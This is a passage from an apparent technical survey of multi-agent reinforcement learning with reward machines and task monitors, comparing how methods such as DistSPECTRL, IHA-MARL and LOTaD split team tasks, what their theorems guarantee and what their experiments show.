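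The ten-agent result is the most striking, but it does not isolate the effect of separate training. The competitors' memory recorded whether the team had met and whether each agent had reached its goal. If every agent's memory covered all ten goals, as this description suggests, it had 1 + 2¹⁰ = 1,025 values, and each agent had to learn what to do in each of them. A DQPRM agent has to track only whether the team has met and whether it has reached its own goal. Giving the side-by-side learners the same small local machines would have shown how much of the advantage came from the machines and how much from separate training.

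The comparison also counts one training step by every agent as a single step, so ten agents that take one step each add one step to the plot. This is fair to the side-by-side learners, whose agents also move at the same time. However, DQPRM needs a simulator in which an agent can practise alone while someone or something supplies the missing events.

Corazza and colleagues later tried a central learner with three agents on a version of the buttons task whose grid was modified to have one-way doors. Because the state space was so large, they ran it on a computer with 515 gigabytes of memory, and it had not converged after a million steps. Two runs are weak evidence about how long a central learner would take, but they do confirm that the problem is computationally demanding.

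In their lecture notes *MARL with Reward Machines*, Alechina and Logan describe a rendezvous test with 25 agents and another in a continuous environment, where two pursuers have to catch moving targets. They also point out that Neary and colleagues took the team machine as given. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione and colleagues, 2026) instead generates the machine from a simplified model of the environment and a logical formula for what the team should achieve. The individual machines come from the strategy that solves the task in the simplified model. Agents still train separately and receive from outside any events they cannot cause themselves.

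## Finding a split when the simple test fails

The bisimilarity test compares the team machine with the local machines on every sequence of events, including sequences that cannot happen in the environment. A split can therefore fail the test even though the agents could complete the task with it. Corazza and colleagues illustrate this with the Generator Task, in which two agents must restore power during a flood.

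Agent 1 has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and agent 2 has to go through the door and switch on the generator. The events are "pipe", "door" and "power". If agent 2 switches on the generator while the pipe is still leaking, the team fails permanently. The team machine has six states: start, pipe closed, door open, ready (pipe closed and door open), unsafe, and done. "Pipe" and "door" can come in either order. "Power" leads from "ready" to "done", but from "door open" to "unsafe".

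Agent 1's local event set is {pipe, door} and agent 2's is {door, power}. Agent 2 observes the door opening but not the pipe event, so it can't tell "door open" from "ready".

### Failure and success in the same state

Projecting the team machine onto agent 2's events merges "start" with "pipe closed", and "door open" with "ready", because the event connecting each pair, "pipe", is not one of agent 2's events. "Power" then leads from the merged "door open" and "ready" state to both "unsafe" and "done", so the projection has to merge those two as well. This merged state is final because it contains "done". Agent 2's machine therefore has three states and gives a reward for "power" after "door" whether or not the generator is flooded.

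Agent 1's machine has four states and accepts its two jobs in either order. On the sequence "door, power, pipe", agent 1's machine reads "door, pipe" and agent 2's machine reads "door, power". Both finish, but the team machine is stuck in "unsafe". The parallel composition of the local machines has six reachable states, as the team machine does, and differs from it in one transition. In the composition, the event "pipe" still leads to completion after "door, power".

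Even so, the agents can succeed without more information. Agent 1 closes the pipe and then unlocks the door, and agent 2 switches on the generator once it hears that the door is open. Corazza and colleagues also place a one-way ramp between the pipe and the door, so agent 1 can't go back to the pipe after unlocking the door, and the sequence door, power, pipe never occurs.

A designer could repair the split by adding "pipe" to agent 2's event set. But agent 2 would then need the complete team machine and an extra message. The ramp makes both unnecessary if the test can take it into account.

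### Adding a rule about the environment

The designer first writes down what the ramp implies, which is that "pipe" never comes after "door". In LTLf, with → for "implies", the rule is

G(door → G ¬X pipe).

Corazza and colleagues draw such rules as causal diagrams, where an arrow from one formula to another means that whenever the first holds, the second must hold. A compiler turns the diagram into a finite automaton C. Here C has three states: "door locked", "door unlocked" and "rule broken". The first two are accepting, and no transition leads out of "rule broken".

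The relaxed test adds this automaton to both sides of the comparison:

R ∥ C ≅ (R₁ ∥ … ∥ R_N) ∥ C,

where R is the team machine, R₁ to R_N are the local machines, ∥ is parallel composition and ≅ means "is bisimilar to". A combined state is final only if C is in an accepting state. After door, power, pipe, C is in "rule broken", so neither side counts the task as complete. The two sides already agreed on every sequence that obeys the rule, because the extra transition needs a "pipe" after a "door". The Generator Task therefore passes.

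This result depends on how the composition treats a missing transition. The team machine has no transition out of "unsafe", while the local machines can still read "pipe". Corazza and colleagues define composition so that a machine with a transition for an event takes it even if the other machine has none. C can then enter "rule broken" on both sides. Under the stricter definition from the previous section, the missing transition would block "pipe" on the team's side only, and the test would still fail. The looser definition works for adding a rule but not for joining the agents' own machines. In the warehouse, it would let a loaded robot's machine record the inspection while a teammate's machine was still in "empty".

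If the relaxed test succeeds and the rule is true, then for every event sequence that can occur in the environment, the team machine is complete exactly when all the local machines are. The same bounds on the team's success probability then apply. Corazza and colleagues also prove that any split that passes the original test passes the relaxed one, whatever the rule.

### The rule has to be true

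Passing the relaxed test is not evidence that the rule is correct. Any split would pass under a rule that forbids every sequence, because neither side could ever complete the task. Someone who knows the environment has to confirm separately that the rule is correct. The proof relies on this condition, although the printed theorem does not list it as a premise.

Suppose the designer is wrong about the ramp and agent 1 can climb back up. Agent 1 unlocks the door, agent 2 floods the generator, and agent 1 returns to close the pipe. Both local machines finish. If the agents did this in every attempt, each agent would have a success rate of 1 but the team would have a success rate of 0, although the bounds imply a team success rate of 1.

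Even a true rule does not prevent the flood. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, agent 2 still switches on the generator and earns its local reward. The theorem holds because agent 1's machine can never finish after that. But agent 2 has no incentive to wait and cannot detect the mistake, so avoiding the flood depends entirely on agent 1's policy.

### Stopping hopeless attempts

The same rule can shorten training. When agent 1 practises alone, it will sometimes unlock the door first and then wander on the wrong side of the ramp until time runs out. Corazza and colleagues combine its local machine with the rule's automaton and calculate the most future reward obtainable from each combined state, counting a transition into "rule broken" as −1. After "door" alone, the only useful event left is "pipe", which would break the rule. The best possible future reward is therefore 0, and the algorithm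 ends the attempt. If attempts last 1,000 steps and agent 1 unlocks the door at step 40, this saves 960 steps.

In 50 runs of the Generator Task, two agents trained separately with the rule converged in about a tenth as many steps as a central learner that controlled both. The rule also helped the central learner. Separate training is usually faster anyway, so the tenfold gain does not measure what the rule contributes.

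Corazza and colleagues also ran 50 trials of a Laboratory Task. A conveyor belt carries two agents into a laboratory that has either a fire or a radioactive spill, with equal probability. Agent 1 can sense only heat and agent 2 only radiation, but both have to go to the right tool for the accident. The team again learned faster than under a central controller. This task needed two rules, one to pass the relaxed test and another to shorten training.

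### Causing an event and hearing about it

A causal rule helps only if the environment excludes the troublesome sequences. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, by Klukas and Neary, changes the events instead. In a projection, a local event set includes either every occurrence of an event type or none, so an agent that needs to be notified of one occurrence of "door" is notified of all of them. The set also doesn't distinguish between an agent that causes an event and one that only needs to know about it.

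Klukas and Neary's example is a maze in which a chess king, a knight and a rook open gates by standing on coloured pressure plates, so that the king can reach a throne. On one route, the pieces have to press the yellow plate twice. The knight has to press it first, because only the knight can jump over the walls around it. The rook presses it the second time, while the knight stands on blue. The rook doesn't need to know about the first press, but if "yellow" is in its event set, it has to track both.

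Their remedy is to label each event with the state of the team machine in which it occurs. "Yellow at stage 1" and "yellow at stage 5" become two separate events, and each labels exactly one transition. Every such indexed event then gets its own machine with three states:

- armed, if the team has not reached the event's stage but still can,
- active, if the team is at that stage now,
- resolved, if the team can no longer reach that stage.

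The machine reads its own event and any other indexed event that changes its status. For the Generator Task without its "unsafe" state, this gives five machines. The table shows each machine's status at every stage of the task.

| Indexed event | Start | Pipe closed | Door open | Ready | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pipe, at start | active | resolved | resolved | resolved | resolved |
| door, at start | active | resolved | resolved | resolved | resolved |
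| door, at pipe closed | armed | active | resolved | resolved | resolved |
| pipe, at door open | armed | resolved | active | resolved | resolved |
| power, at ready | armed | armed | armed | active | resolved |

No two columns are the same, so the five statuses together identify the stage, which is the central step in the proof. Each indexed event is active at exactly one stage, and every stage except the last has at least one active event. Of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of statuses, only the five in the table can occur.

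Agent 2 uses the machine in the last row. It receives no message when agent 1 finishes its first job and one message when agent 1 finishes the second, whichever order agent 1 chose. With ordinary event types, agent 2 would need a message about each job. Even with the index, agent 2 still needs a message to learn that the pipe is closed. The sender must also know at which stage the event happened, and agent 1 knows this because it does both jobs itself.

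### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem requires a deterministic team machine with a single end state that is final. Every state must be reachable from the start, and the end state must be reachable from every other state. Under these conditions, the three-state machines combine into an exact copy of the indexed team machine, with states matched one to one, which is a stronger result than bisimilarity. The designer also does not have to search for suitable event sets.

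The original Generator Task does not meet these conditions, because no path leads from "unsafe" to "done". Nor does any task machine with a state for permanent failure. A designer can delete such states, as in the table, but the machines then no longer record the failure, and something else has to keep agent 2 away from the generator.

Indexing can also produce many machines. The warehouse's team machine has 12 transitions for collecting parcels and one for the inspection, so indexing yields 13 three-state machines, while projection needed only three machines. With ten robots, indexing would yield 10 × 2⁹ + 1 = 5,121 machines, but a team that commits to one order of collection would use only eleven.

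### Contracts between subtasks

Klukas and Neary turn each subtask into a contract, which states what an agent must achieve without naming the agent. A contract contains a set of indexed events, the combined machine for those events, a time limit and a required success probability for each event, and a rule for choosing which event the team attempts next.

The success probability is the lowest probability of causing the event within the time limit, over every state where the agent might have to start. The requirements along a route can therefore be multiplied, however the previous subtask ended. If a route has five events and each agent meets a requirement of 0.99, the team completes the route with a probability of at least 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Any agent that meets a contract can replace another without changes to the rest of the team, as long as the new assignment is feasible; the knight,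 for instance, can't stand on two plates at once.

The team attempts one event at a time, and agents with no part in it stay idle. Klukas and Neary assume that idle agents neither affect the environment nor get in the way. This is weaker than the previous section's assumption that agents always move independently, but attempting events one at a time takes longer. If three warehouse robots each need 20 steps to fetch a parcel, they need 60 steps working one after another and 20 working at the same time.

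The IHA-MARL learning algorithm assigns events to agents during training. An optimiser chooses a route, and for each event an agent and a required success rate, so that the team reaches its target with the least improvement over current success rates. The algorithm then trains the agents that fall furthest short of their requirements, measures their success again and repeats the optimisation.

In the chess maze, the optimiser first sent the team along the upper route and assigned the first yellow plate to the king. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded at that plate in about 1 per cent of tests and reached the throne in 55 per cent. The optimiser switched to the lower route and later assigned two of its plates to the knight. By 2.75 million steps, the estimated success rates for the six events on the route were between 0.98 and 1.00. The team completed the maze in the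 one run that Klukas and Neary recorded.

### What the contract experiments measured

Klukas and Neary also tested IHA-MARL on three benchmarks: the buttons task for three agents, a task in which two agents press four buttons, and a kitchen in which two cooks make and deliver soup. They trained it five times on each. In the final evaluation, with 50 test attempts per training run, every team completed its task. Some attempts took longer than those of the competing methods, as expected when agents take turns.

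These are observed success rates, not the worst-case probabilities in the contracts. IHA-MARL estimates each agent's success at an event from 128 test attempts with sampled starting states. Even if all 128 attempts succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 97.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample could also miss a rare starting state from which the agent always fails.

The three competing methods used neural networks. One gave every agent the whole team task, another fixed a split in advance, and the third chose among ten splits during training. Their reliability varied across benchmarks. In separate timing tests with three training runs each, they took roughly 7 to 11 times as long as IHA-MARL. On the buttons task, the median time was 1.1 seconds for IHA-MARL and between 10.2 and 10.8 seconds for the others. On the kitchen task, it was 132 seconds for IHA-MARL and between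 1,369 and 1,447 seconds for the others.

The timing tests provide little evidence about contracts themselves. IHA-MARL learned with tables, which take much less computation to update than neural networks, and Klukas and Neary acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from that of the assignment method. The tests also stopped after a set amount of training, not when a method reached a given success rate. In the kitchen, IHA-MARL had some extra help because it treated the soup's cooking time as a waiting period whose chance of finishing on time could be calculated.

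### Deriving the machines from a strategy

All of these methods start from a finished team machine. Varricchione and colleagues generate the team machine and the local machines together, from a formula in alternating-time temporal logic. This logic describes what a group of agents can bring about. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U ψ

means that the agents in A have a joint strategy that keeps φ true until ψ becomes true. For the Generator Task, φ could be "the generator is off" and ψ "the generator is on and the pipe is closed".

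The designer has to supply a simplified model of the environment as well as the formula. The model lists high-level states such as "door open", high-level actions such as "unlock the door", and the facts each agent can observe. A program called a model checker then looks for a strategy in which every agent takes the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. Agent 2 can't tell "door open" from "ready", so it has to do the same thing in both, and the strategy has to keep the team out of "door open". Agent 1 therefore closes the pipe before the door opens, and agent 2 switches on the generator as soon as it does.

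The team machine records the steps of this strategy, and each agent's machine merges the steps that the agent can't distinguish. Agent 1's machine now requires "pipe" before "door", so the sequence door, power, pipe no longer completes it, with or without a ramp. The drawback is that the team machine now accepts the jobs in only one order, as happens when a single agent's machine is built from a single plan.

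The model must be what Varricchione and colleagues call a safe abstraction. For every high-level step in the model, there must be a joint policy that carries it out in the real environment from every matching state. With the one-way ramp, a model that lets agent 1 unlock the door and then close the pipe would not be safe. The method also assumes that every agent can observe a violation of φ, so agent 1 would need to know when the generator is on.

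Varricchione and colleagues prove that the team machine and the combined local machines give the same rewards on every event sequence that the strategy can produce, so no bisimilarity test is needed. They then derive the familiar bounds on the team's success probability and state them for any joint policy. However, the proof of the bounds relies on the reward result, and trained agents can produce event sequences that the strategy does not. Suppose the strategy has two robots press separate buttons in the same step, but one robot presses its button three steps early. Each local machine finishes when its own robot presses its button. The team machine requires both events in the same step, so it doesn't move, even though the robots have satisfied the formula.

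In experiments on the buttons task, a ten-agent rendezvous and an office task, the generated machines did as well as or better than machines from earlier papers, and nobody had to design a team machine by hand.

### Building the machines from a plan

Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, such as pushing a heavy box together. In *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, Trapasso and Jonsson leave this coordination to planning software and let the agents learn only how to get into position. The designer supplies a goal and a description of every high-level action that affects shared objects, including its preconditions, its effects and how many agents it needs. These effects must be deterministic, though an agent's own movements can be random. Each agent must also be able to wait without anything happening to it.

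The planner produces a partial-order plan, which orders two actions only where one depends on the other. The method then puts all the actions into a sequence that respects those dependencies and gives each agent a machine for the actions that involve it. In one example, two agents push a box from room a to room b, and agent 1 then carries a pen from a to c. Agent 1's machine has four states. It leaves the first when both agents and the box are in room a, the second when agent 1 is back in a with the pen, and the third when agent 1 is in c holding the pen.

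Agent 1 can't bring agent 2 to room a, so it goes there and waits. Once the last condition is true, the joint push happens automatically. This requires all agents to broadcast the high-level effects of their actions. In the Generator Task, a closed pipe would be a precondition for using the generator, and agent 2 would wait until agent 1 announced that the pipe was closed. The plan therefore relies on a message, whereas Corazza and colleagues use a fact about the environment.

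Trapasso and Jonsson rely on known results to show that the plan reaches the goal, though it may not be the quickest plan, and they offer no new theorem about the learned policies. They compared their method, MAPRL, with a central learner that used a handwritten reward machine and with agents that learned independently. On two office tasks with two agents, MAPRL needed 600 and 900 training steps to reach a nearly optimal policy, while the central learner needed 21,000 and 65,000. On seven larger tasks with five to ten agents, MAPRL needed between 63,000 and 1,167,000 steps, and the central learner's tables were too large to use. The independent learners solved none of the nine tasks within 1.7 million steps.

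Much of this advantage comes from what MAPRL receives in advance. The planner has already worked out which agents must meet and in what order, and the joint actions happen without any learning, while the independent learners had to discover all of this by trial and error. The results show that dividing the work between planner and learner works with up to ten agents, provided that someone can write an accurate description of the joint actions.

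### Choosing a split during training

A task can also have too many valid splits. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) describes three robots that have to repair two communication stations. Any two of them must first meet at headquarters, and then the team visits the red and yellow stations in either order. Robots 1 and 2 could meet, and then robot 2 could go to yellow and robot 3 to red. Or robots 2 and 3 could meet and leave both stations to robot 1. Both splits pass the bisimilarity test. But part of the floor is a hazardous area that only one robot can enter at a time, and nobody knows this beforehand. The team machine does not contain the facts that determine which split is faster, or whether a split works at all.

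Their method, LOTaD, starts with a list of valid splits. It gives a higher score to splits in which agents have few events to follow and similar numbers of them, and keeps the best few. Each training attempt then uses one of these splits. The method chooses it with a rule known as upper confidence bounds, which favours splits that have done well and splits that it has rarely tried. In the usual form of the rule, the score of a split is

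average result so far + c √(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of attempts, n is the number of attempts with this split, and c sets how much the method explores. Suppose c is 0.5 and there have been 100 attempts. A split with an average of 0.6 over 80 attempts scores 0.72, and one with an average of 0.5 over five attempts scores 0.98. The method tries the less familiar split next.

All agents share one neural network, which receives the chosen split as an input along with the agent's own observation and machine state, so what an agent learns about reaching the red station under one split can help under another. The agents also train together in the same environment, so they can learn not to block each other in the hazardous area, which agents that train alone cannot learn. To help with this, Shah and colleagues give each agent a view of the whole team's progress as well as its own. An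 agent that relies on this view when it acts needs information about every event in the task, which removes much of the reduction in communication that a split is supposed to provide.

The designer still has to supply the team machine and a correct labelling function, but not a map or a list of what each robot does well. A valid split has the same guarantee as in the previous section. The best split may not be among the few that LOTaD keeps, because LOTaD ranks them before it has any information about the environment. For the Generator Task, LOTaD could not use the split in which agent 2 gets no information about the pipe, because that split fails the test that every candidate must pass.

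Shah and colleagues report better results than their baselines in several environments, including some where the agents' movements affect each other. Klukas and Neary's comparison also included LOTaD, which chose among ten splits and did not match IHA-MARL's perfect success rate on every benchmark.

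## Giving every agent the same monitor and settling differences by majority vote

In DistSPECTRL, which Eappen and Jagannathan built on SPECTRL, the designer writes one specification, a compiler turns it into a task monitor, and every robot carries an identical copy. This avoids splitting a team machine into a different machine for each robot, which requires someone to work out which events belong in each one. The monitor copies advance separately while the robots work alone, but they have to agree wherever the task involves the whole team.

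### Conditions on one robot and on the team

DistSPECTRL keeps SPECTRL's four constructs and divides its predicates into two classes. A local predicate is a condition on one agent's own state, while a global predicate is a condition on the joint state of the team. "Reach" has a version in each class, with the values

reach_lo(x) = 1 − d(s_i, x),

reach_gl(x̄) = 1 − d(s̄, x̄).

Here s_i is the state of robot i, s̄ is the joint state, and x̄ lists a target for every robot. As in SPECTRL, d is the largest difference in any coordinate, and a predicate is true when its value is positive.

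Because d takes the largest difference, the global value depends only on the robot furthest from its target. If three robots are 0.2, 0.5 and 3 metres from the inspection point, their local values are 0.8, 0.5 and −2, and the global value is −2.

The warehouse task becomes

achieve reach_lo(shelf) ; achieve reach_gl(inspection).

This specification doesn't name any robot. Eappen and Jagannathan assume that all agents have the same kinds of states and actions, and every robot runs the same monitor. "Shelf" therefore means the same place for all of them, unless each robot's state includes the location of its own shelf. This form is less suited to teams whose members have different jobs, as in the buttons task.

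### One monitor, several copies

The compiler produces what Eappen and Jagannathan call a composite task monitor. It has the same components as a SPECTRL monitor, but it divides the registers, guards, update rules and transitions into local and global ones. A local guard depends on one robot's state and register values, while a global guard depends on the joint state and the register values.

Each robot i stores its own monitor state q_i and its own register values v_i. Its policy has the form

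π_i(s_i, v_i, q_i) = (a_i, δ_i),

where a_i is a movement and δ_i is the monitor transition that the robot wants to take. Robot 1 can reach its shelf at step 12 and move its copy from "empty" to "loaded" while the other two copies are still in "empty". This requires no message, because reach_lo(shelf) depends only on robot 1's position.

Each robot also earns its own reward, which DistSPECTRL calculates from that robot's copy of the monitor using SPECTRL's shaping formula. Partial credit for a joint goal depends on the robot farthest from the inspection point. If the robots are 0.2, 0.5 and 3 metres away, robot 1 can move anywhere within 3 metres of the point without changing the global value. Only robot 3 can raise that value, and when it does, all three robots earn more, so the learner has to work out which robot's movement was responsible.

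### How one dissenter ruins the task

In DistSPECTRL's language, the task "each robot reaches P on its own, or all robots reach Q together" is

achieve reach_lo(P) or achieve reach_gl(Q).

If even one robot goes to P and stays there, the others fail at Q, because the guard for Q also depends on that robot's position. The robot's reward gives it no reason to act differently, since its copy of the monitor has already entered a final state with a positive score.

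The longer task, in which visiting P or P′ alone commits a robot to a later meeting at Q or Q′, is

[achieve reach_lo(P) ; achieve reach_gl(Q)] or [achieve reach_lo(P′) ; achieve reach_gl(Q′)].

Once a robot has visited P, its copy of the monitor can't switch to the other branch, because SPECTRL's monitors have no transitions back to earlier states. The robots therefore have to agree on a branch at the start.

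### Choosing where the copies must agree

A synchronisation state is a monitor state at which all agents must choose the same next transition. Eappen and Jagannathan pick these states with three rules:

1. Every global state is a synchronisation state. A state is global if at least one transition with a global guard leads out of it.
2. Among the remaining states, every branching state is a candidate, meaning a state with more than one way forward.
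3. A candidate drops out if its branches rejoin before they reach any global state.

In the task with P and Q, the start is a global state because the transition for Q has a global guard. In the longer task, the start is a branching state, and its branches lead to different joint goals without rejoining. The states after P and P′ are global.

The third rule avoids unnecessary votes. Suppose each robot may collect a parcel from either of two shelves before a joint inspection. The two branches rejoin before the inspection, so robot 1 can use one shelf and robot 2 the other without communicating.

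Eappen and Jagannathan also give an example with two choices in a row. The robots can all finish together at P′, or each can go to Q alone. From Q, they can finish alone at P or together at R. The robots must agree on both choices, because one option in each is a joint goal.

### Wait, vote and move together

When a copy of the monitor enters a synchronisation state, it waits until every other copy is in the same state. Each robot's policy then proposes a transition, and all copies take the one with the most votes. The winning transition always has a majority when there are two options and an odd number of robots, but it may not when there are three or more options.

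Only the monitor waits, since the policy still outputs a movement for the robot at every step. Suppose the three warehouse robots collect their parcels at steps 12, 20 and 35. "Loaded" is a global state, so the first two robots' copies of the monitor wait in that state until step 35, but the robots themselves can already drive to the inspection point.

Suppose that at step 60 the robots are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 metres from the inspection point. The global value is 0.2, so the guard is true and the copies may move to "inspected". Robots 1 and 2 propose this move and robot 3 proposes the self-loop, so the vote moves all three copies to "inspected". The vote can therefore determine when a monitor advances, even if it has only one transition to a new state.

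During training, a central program collects the proposals and shares the winning transition, but after training the robots have to exchange their proposals themselves. The copies do not need to communicate between synchronisation states.

### The joint state is still needed after training

The vote determines which transition the copies take, but the global guard uses the joint state to check whether all three robots are at the inspection point. Eappen and Jagannathan therefore make two exceptions to the rule that a deployed robot uses only local information. Both the global predicates that allow transitions and the rules that update registers for global goals can access the joint state.

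In a warehouse, this information has to come from a source such as an overhead camera or position messages from every robot. Under the unanimity rule for local reward machines, by contrast, the robots' votes determine whether a shared event has occurred.

The robots could evaluate reach_gl without knowing the complete joint state. Each robot can calculate 1 minus its distance from its target and send that number to the others. The smallest of these numbers is the global value. DistSPECTRL doesn't include this shortcut, which works only because the predicate can be split into one condition per robot. The condition "no two robots are within a metre of each other" can't be split this way, so the robots would have to share their positions.

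### When the losing voter cannot follow

A global guard that depends only on positions is true for every robot or for none, so if one copy of the monitor can take the winning transition, all of them can. A local guard can be true for some robots and false for others. In the longer task, suppose all three copies are still at the start, robots 1 and 2 are at P, and robot 3 is at P′, 5 metres from P. The robots vote two to one for the transition through P. The formal definition allows a transition only if its guard is true, and robot 3's guard is false, so its copy cannot take the winning transition.

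Eappen and Jagannathan never say what happens to robot 3's copy. There are at least three ways to fill the gap, and each changes the system:

- The copy could move anyway. It would then record a visit to P that never took place. If the register stored the value of reach_lo(P) at that moment, it would hold 1 − 5 = −4, and robot 3 could not finish with a positive score.
- The copy could stay at the start until robot 3 reaches P. The other copies would wait for it before the joint goal, so the team could still succeed. But "start" does not record that the team has chosen P, so robot 3 would need additional memory to stop it from choosing P′ again.
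- The vote could count only when the winning guard is true for every robot. All three robots would then have to be at P in the same step, which turns a local goal into a joint one.

The second option seems to fit the purpose of the vote best, since it lets robots arrive at different times but still commits them to one branch. It would need a monitor with separate states for "chose P" and "visited P".

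### What the theorems promise

A run is the sequence of the team's joint states and actions in one attempt. An augmented run also includes the monitor states, register values and transitions. The paper's first theorem is that a run satisfies the specification if and only if some augmented run with the same movements gives every robot a positive score.

This guarantees that suitable transitions exist, as the corresponding theorem does for one robot, but not that the policies propose them or that the vote selects them.

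The definition of an augmented run contains no vote, so the suitable transitions may be ones that the voting protocol forbids. In the longer task, suppose robots 1 and 2 visit P, robot 3 visits P′, and all three then meet at Q and later at Q′. Copies 1 and 2 can finish through the first branch and copy 3 through the second, all with positive scores. According to the theorem, this run satisfies the specification, although the team completed neither branch together. If the copies had to take the same transition at the start, they could not finish through different branches.

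The second theorem takes SPECTRL's result that shaping preserves the order of attempts and applies it to each robot separately.

Shaping therefore preserves the order of attempts according to each robot's own score. In the task with P and Q, suppose that in one attempt robot 3 goes to P while its teammates wait at Q, and in another all three head for Q and run out of time. The team fails in both, but robot 3 scores higher in the first, and the shaped reward correctly keeps that order.

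Eappen and Jagannathan want policies that maximise the probability that the team satisfies the specification. Neither theorem shows that training finds such policies or that a trained team succeeds with any particular probability. They acknowledge that convergence is harder to guarantee for the neural networks they use.

### Training in small groups first

Joint goals become harder to reach by chance as the team grows. Two untrained robots might be at the same place in the same step, but ten rarely will. Eappen and Jagannathan therefore train small groups on the complete specification and then merge them into larger ones.

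They justify this with a property they call MA-distributive. A specification has this property if, whenever two separate groups satisfy it together, each group also satisfies it by itself. A requirement to meet qualifies, because if all ten robots meet at Q, any two of them also meet at Q. All specifications made from reach_lo and reach_gl have this property.

Their third theorem states that if a team of N agents satisfies any such specification, the team can be divided into ⌊N/k⌋ groups of at least k agents that all satisfy it too. As printed, the theorem allows any k from 1 to N − 1. But the definition requires each group to be smaller than the team, and a k above N/2 leaves only one group, which is the whole team. The theorem therefore holds only for k up to N/2. The scaling experiments are unaffected because they use a k of 2 with teams of six or ten agents.

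Some specifications lack the property. Suppose N robots must collect x pieces of fruit, and each can carry at most x/N. Every robot must carry a full load, so no smaller group can complete the task.

With ten robots and groups that double in size, training has three stages:

1. Five pairs each learn the complete task, independently of the other pairs.
2. Two groups of at least four robots continue from the policies learned in pairs.
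3. All ten robots train together.

A new stage begins when every group satisfies the specification for its own members. A bonus that grows with the stage number keeps rewards rising from one stage to the next, so agents are not penalized for reaching a harder stage. Each policy also receives the stage number as an input.

The theorem guarantees only that when the whole team completes the task, each group within it does too. The converse can fail. If five pairs of robots meet at Q at five different times, each pair has completed its version of the task, but the ten robots have never all met at once. Success in small groups gives the next stage of training a better starting point, but the team still has to learn to meet all together.

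### Results with three and eight agents

The main experiments used three agents that moved in two or three dimensions and chose their own velocity. A separate test used eight allied units in the computer game StarCraft II. Eappen and Jagannathan trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps.

In the first task, φ₁, all agents must meet at (5, 0) and then at (0, 0). Task φ₂ adds a meeting at (3, 0). In φ₃, each agent first goes to (5, 0) alone, and the team then meets at (0, 0) and (3, 0). In φ₄, each agent visits either (3, 0) or (5, 10) before starting φ₃. The three-dimensional task has the same form as φ₃. In StarCraft II, the whole team must move away from the enemy, then each unit must get within shooting range, and they must do this three times.

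The table gives each method's satisfaction percentage at the end of training. The centralised method uses one SPECTRL monitor and one controller for the whole team. In the last column, the agents have copies of the monitor, but their policies do not receive the monitor state. The figures in that column come from the May 2022 workshop version of the paper.

| Task | DistSPECTRL | Centralised SPECTRL | No monitor state in the policy |
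|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 99.62 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| φ₂ | 99.05 | 97.38 | 0.00 |
| φ₃ | 97.59 | 96.81 | 71.94 |
| φ₄ | 97.31 | 90.78 | 0.00 |
| Three dimensions | 98.49 | 99.60 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft II | 86.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The centralised monitor scores higher on φ₁ and in three dimensions. Four of the six differences between the two SPECTRL methods are under two percentage points, so they are little evidence for either method. DistSPECTRL is more clearly ahead on φ₄, by 6.5 points, and in StarCraft II, where the centralised method scores 0.

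A centralised monitor has to record which units have completed each local part of the task. With eight units, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations each time the units have to get within shooting range. Eappen and Jagannathan attribute much of the centralised method's difficulty to this growth in combinations. However, the centralised controller also had to choose actions for eight units at once, with 14 possible actions each, so its score of 0 can't be attributed to the monitor's size alone.

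Eappen and Jagannathan's percentages also include partial completion, on a scale from no subtasks completed to all of them, so the table does not show how often the eight StarCraft II units completed the whole task. That task has six subtasks. If they count equally, a team that always completed the first five but never the sixth would score 83.3, not far below DistSPECTRL's 86.79.

The reward machine baseline covers only φ₁, and Eappen and Jagannathan's published code runs it in a modified environment, so the baseline provides little evidence on whether monitors or reward machines work better for teams.

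### No tabled task needs a vote between branches

Five of the six tasks contain no "or", so their agents never have to choose between branches. Task φ₄ offers a choice between (3, 0) and (5, 10), but both branches lead to the local goal at (5, 0) before the first meeting, so the third rule removes the vote. One agent can visit (3, 0) and another (5, 10) without conflict.

All six tasks still have synchronisation states because they all include joint goals. At these states, the vote decides only whether the copies move on or take the self-loop. The table contains no case where some robots try to meet at Q and others at Q′, which is the problem the longer example was meant to illustrate.

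An appendix to the later version includes a task whose branches do lead to joint goals before they rejoin, so the agents have to agree on one branch. Eappen and Jagannathan report the result as a learning curve, without a final percentage. The curve is evidence that the method can be trained on a task with such a choice, but it does not show how much the vote contributes.

The runs without the monitor state also leave that question open, because the copies of the monitor still wait and vote at synchronisation states. The policies do not know their stage, but they earn the same shaped reward, and each copy cycles through its transitions until it finds one that is available. The Eappen and Jagannathan code page lists a mode without the monitor state but none without voting.

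Even the benefit of the monitor state is uncertain on some tasks. Policies without it score 0.00 on φ₁ and 71.94 on φ₃ in the Eappen and Jagannathan workshop paper, but 91.17 and 94.77 in their June 2022 version. On φ₃, the newer figure is less than three points below DistSPECTRL's. A direct test of the vote would use the appendix task and compare the full method with a variant in which policies still receive the monitor state but each agent's copy of the monitor chooses its transitions independently.

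### Results with six and ten agents

Eappen and Jagannathan tested the staged training on larger teams, with ten agents on φ₁ and six on φ₃, in attempts of up to 500 steps. They compared it with the centralised method and with DistSPECTRL without stages.

The stages helped less for small teams and simpler tasks. On φ₃, which mixes local and joint goals, Eappen and Jagannathan found the stages crucial with as few as six agents. In their results for larger teams, DistSPECTRL without stages scored as low as 0. Copies of a small monitor are therefore not enough on their own. They keep each agent's record short, but the agents still have to reach the joint goal often enough to learn from it.

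These scaling tests also used a version of PPO with a centralised critic, a network that estimates future reward during training from information about the whole team. In most of the other experiments, each agent had its own critic. The experiments with three agents and those with larger teams therefore differ in more than team size.

### Later work takes the choice away from the agents

*Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scales to 32 agents by leaving out joint goals. Each agent gets its own formula in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits and graded truth values. The only requirement that connects the agents is that they must not collide. A neural network plans a series of waypoints for each agent, and a separate controller steers the agent between them and avoids collisions.

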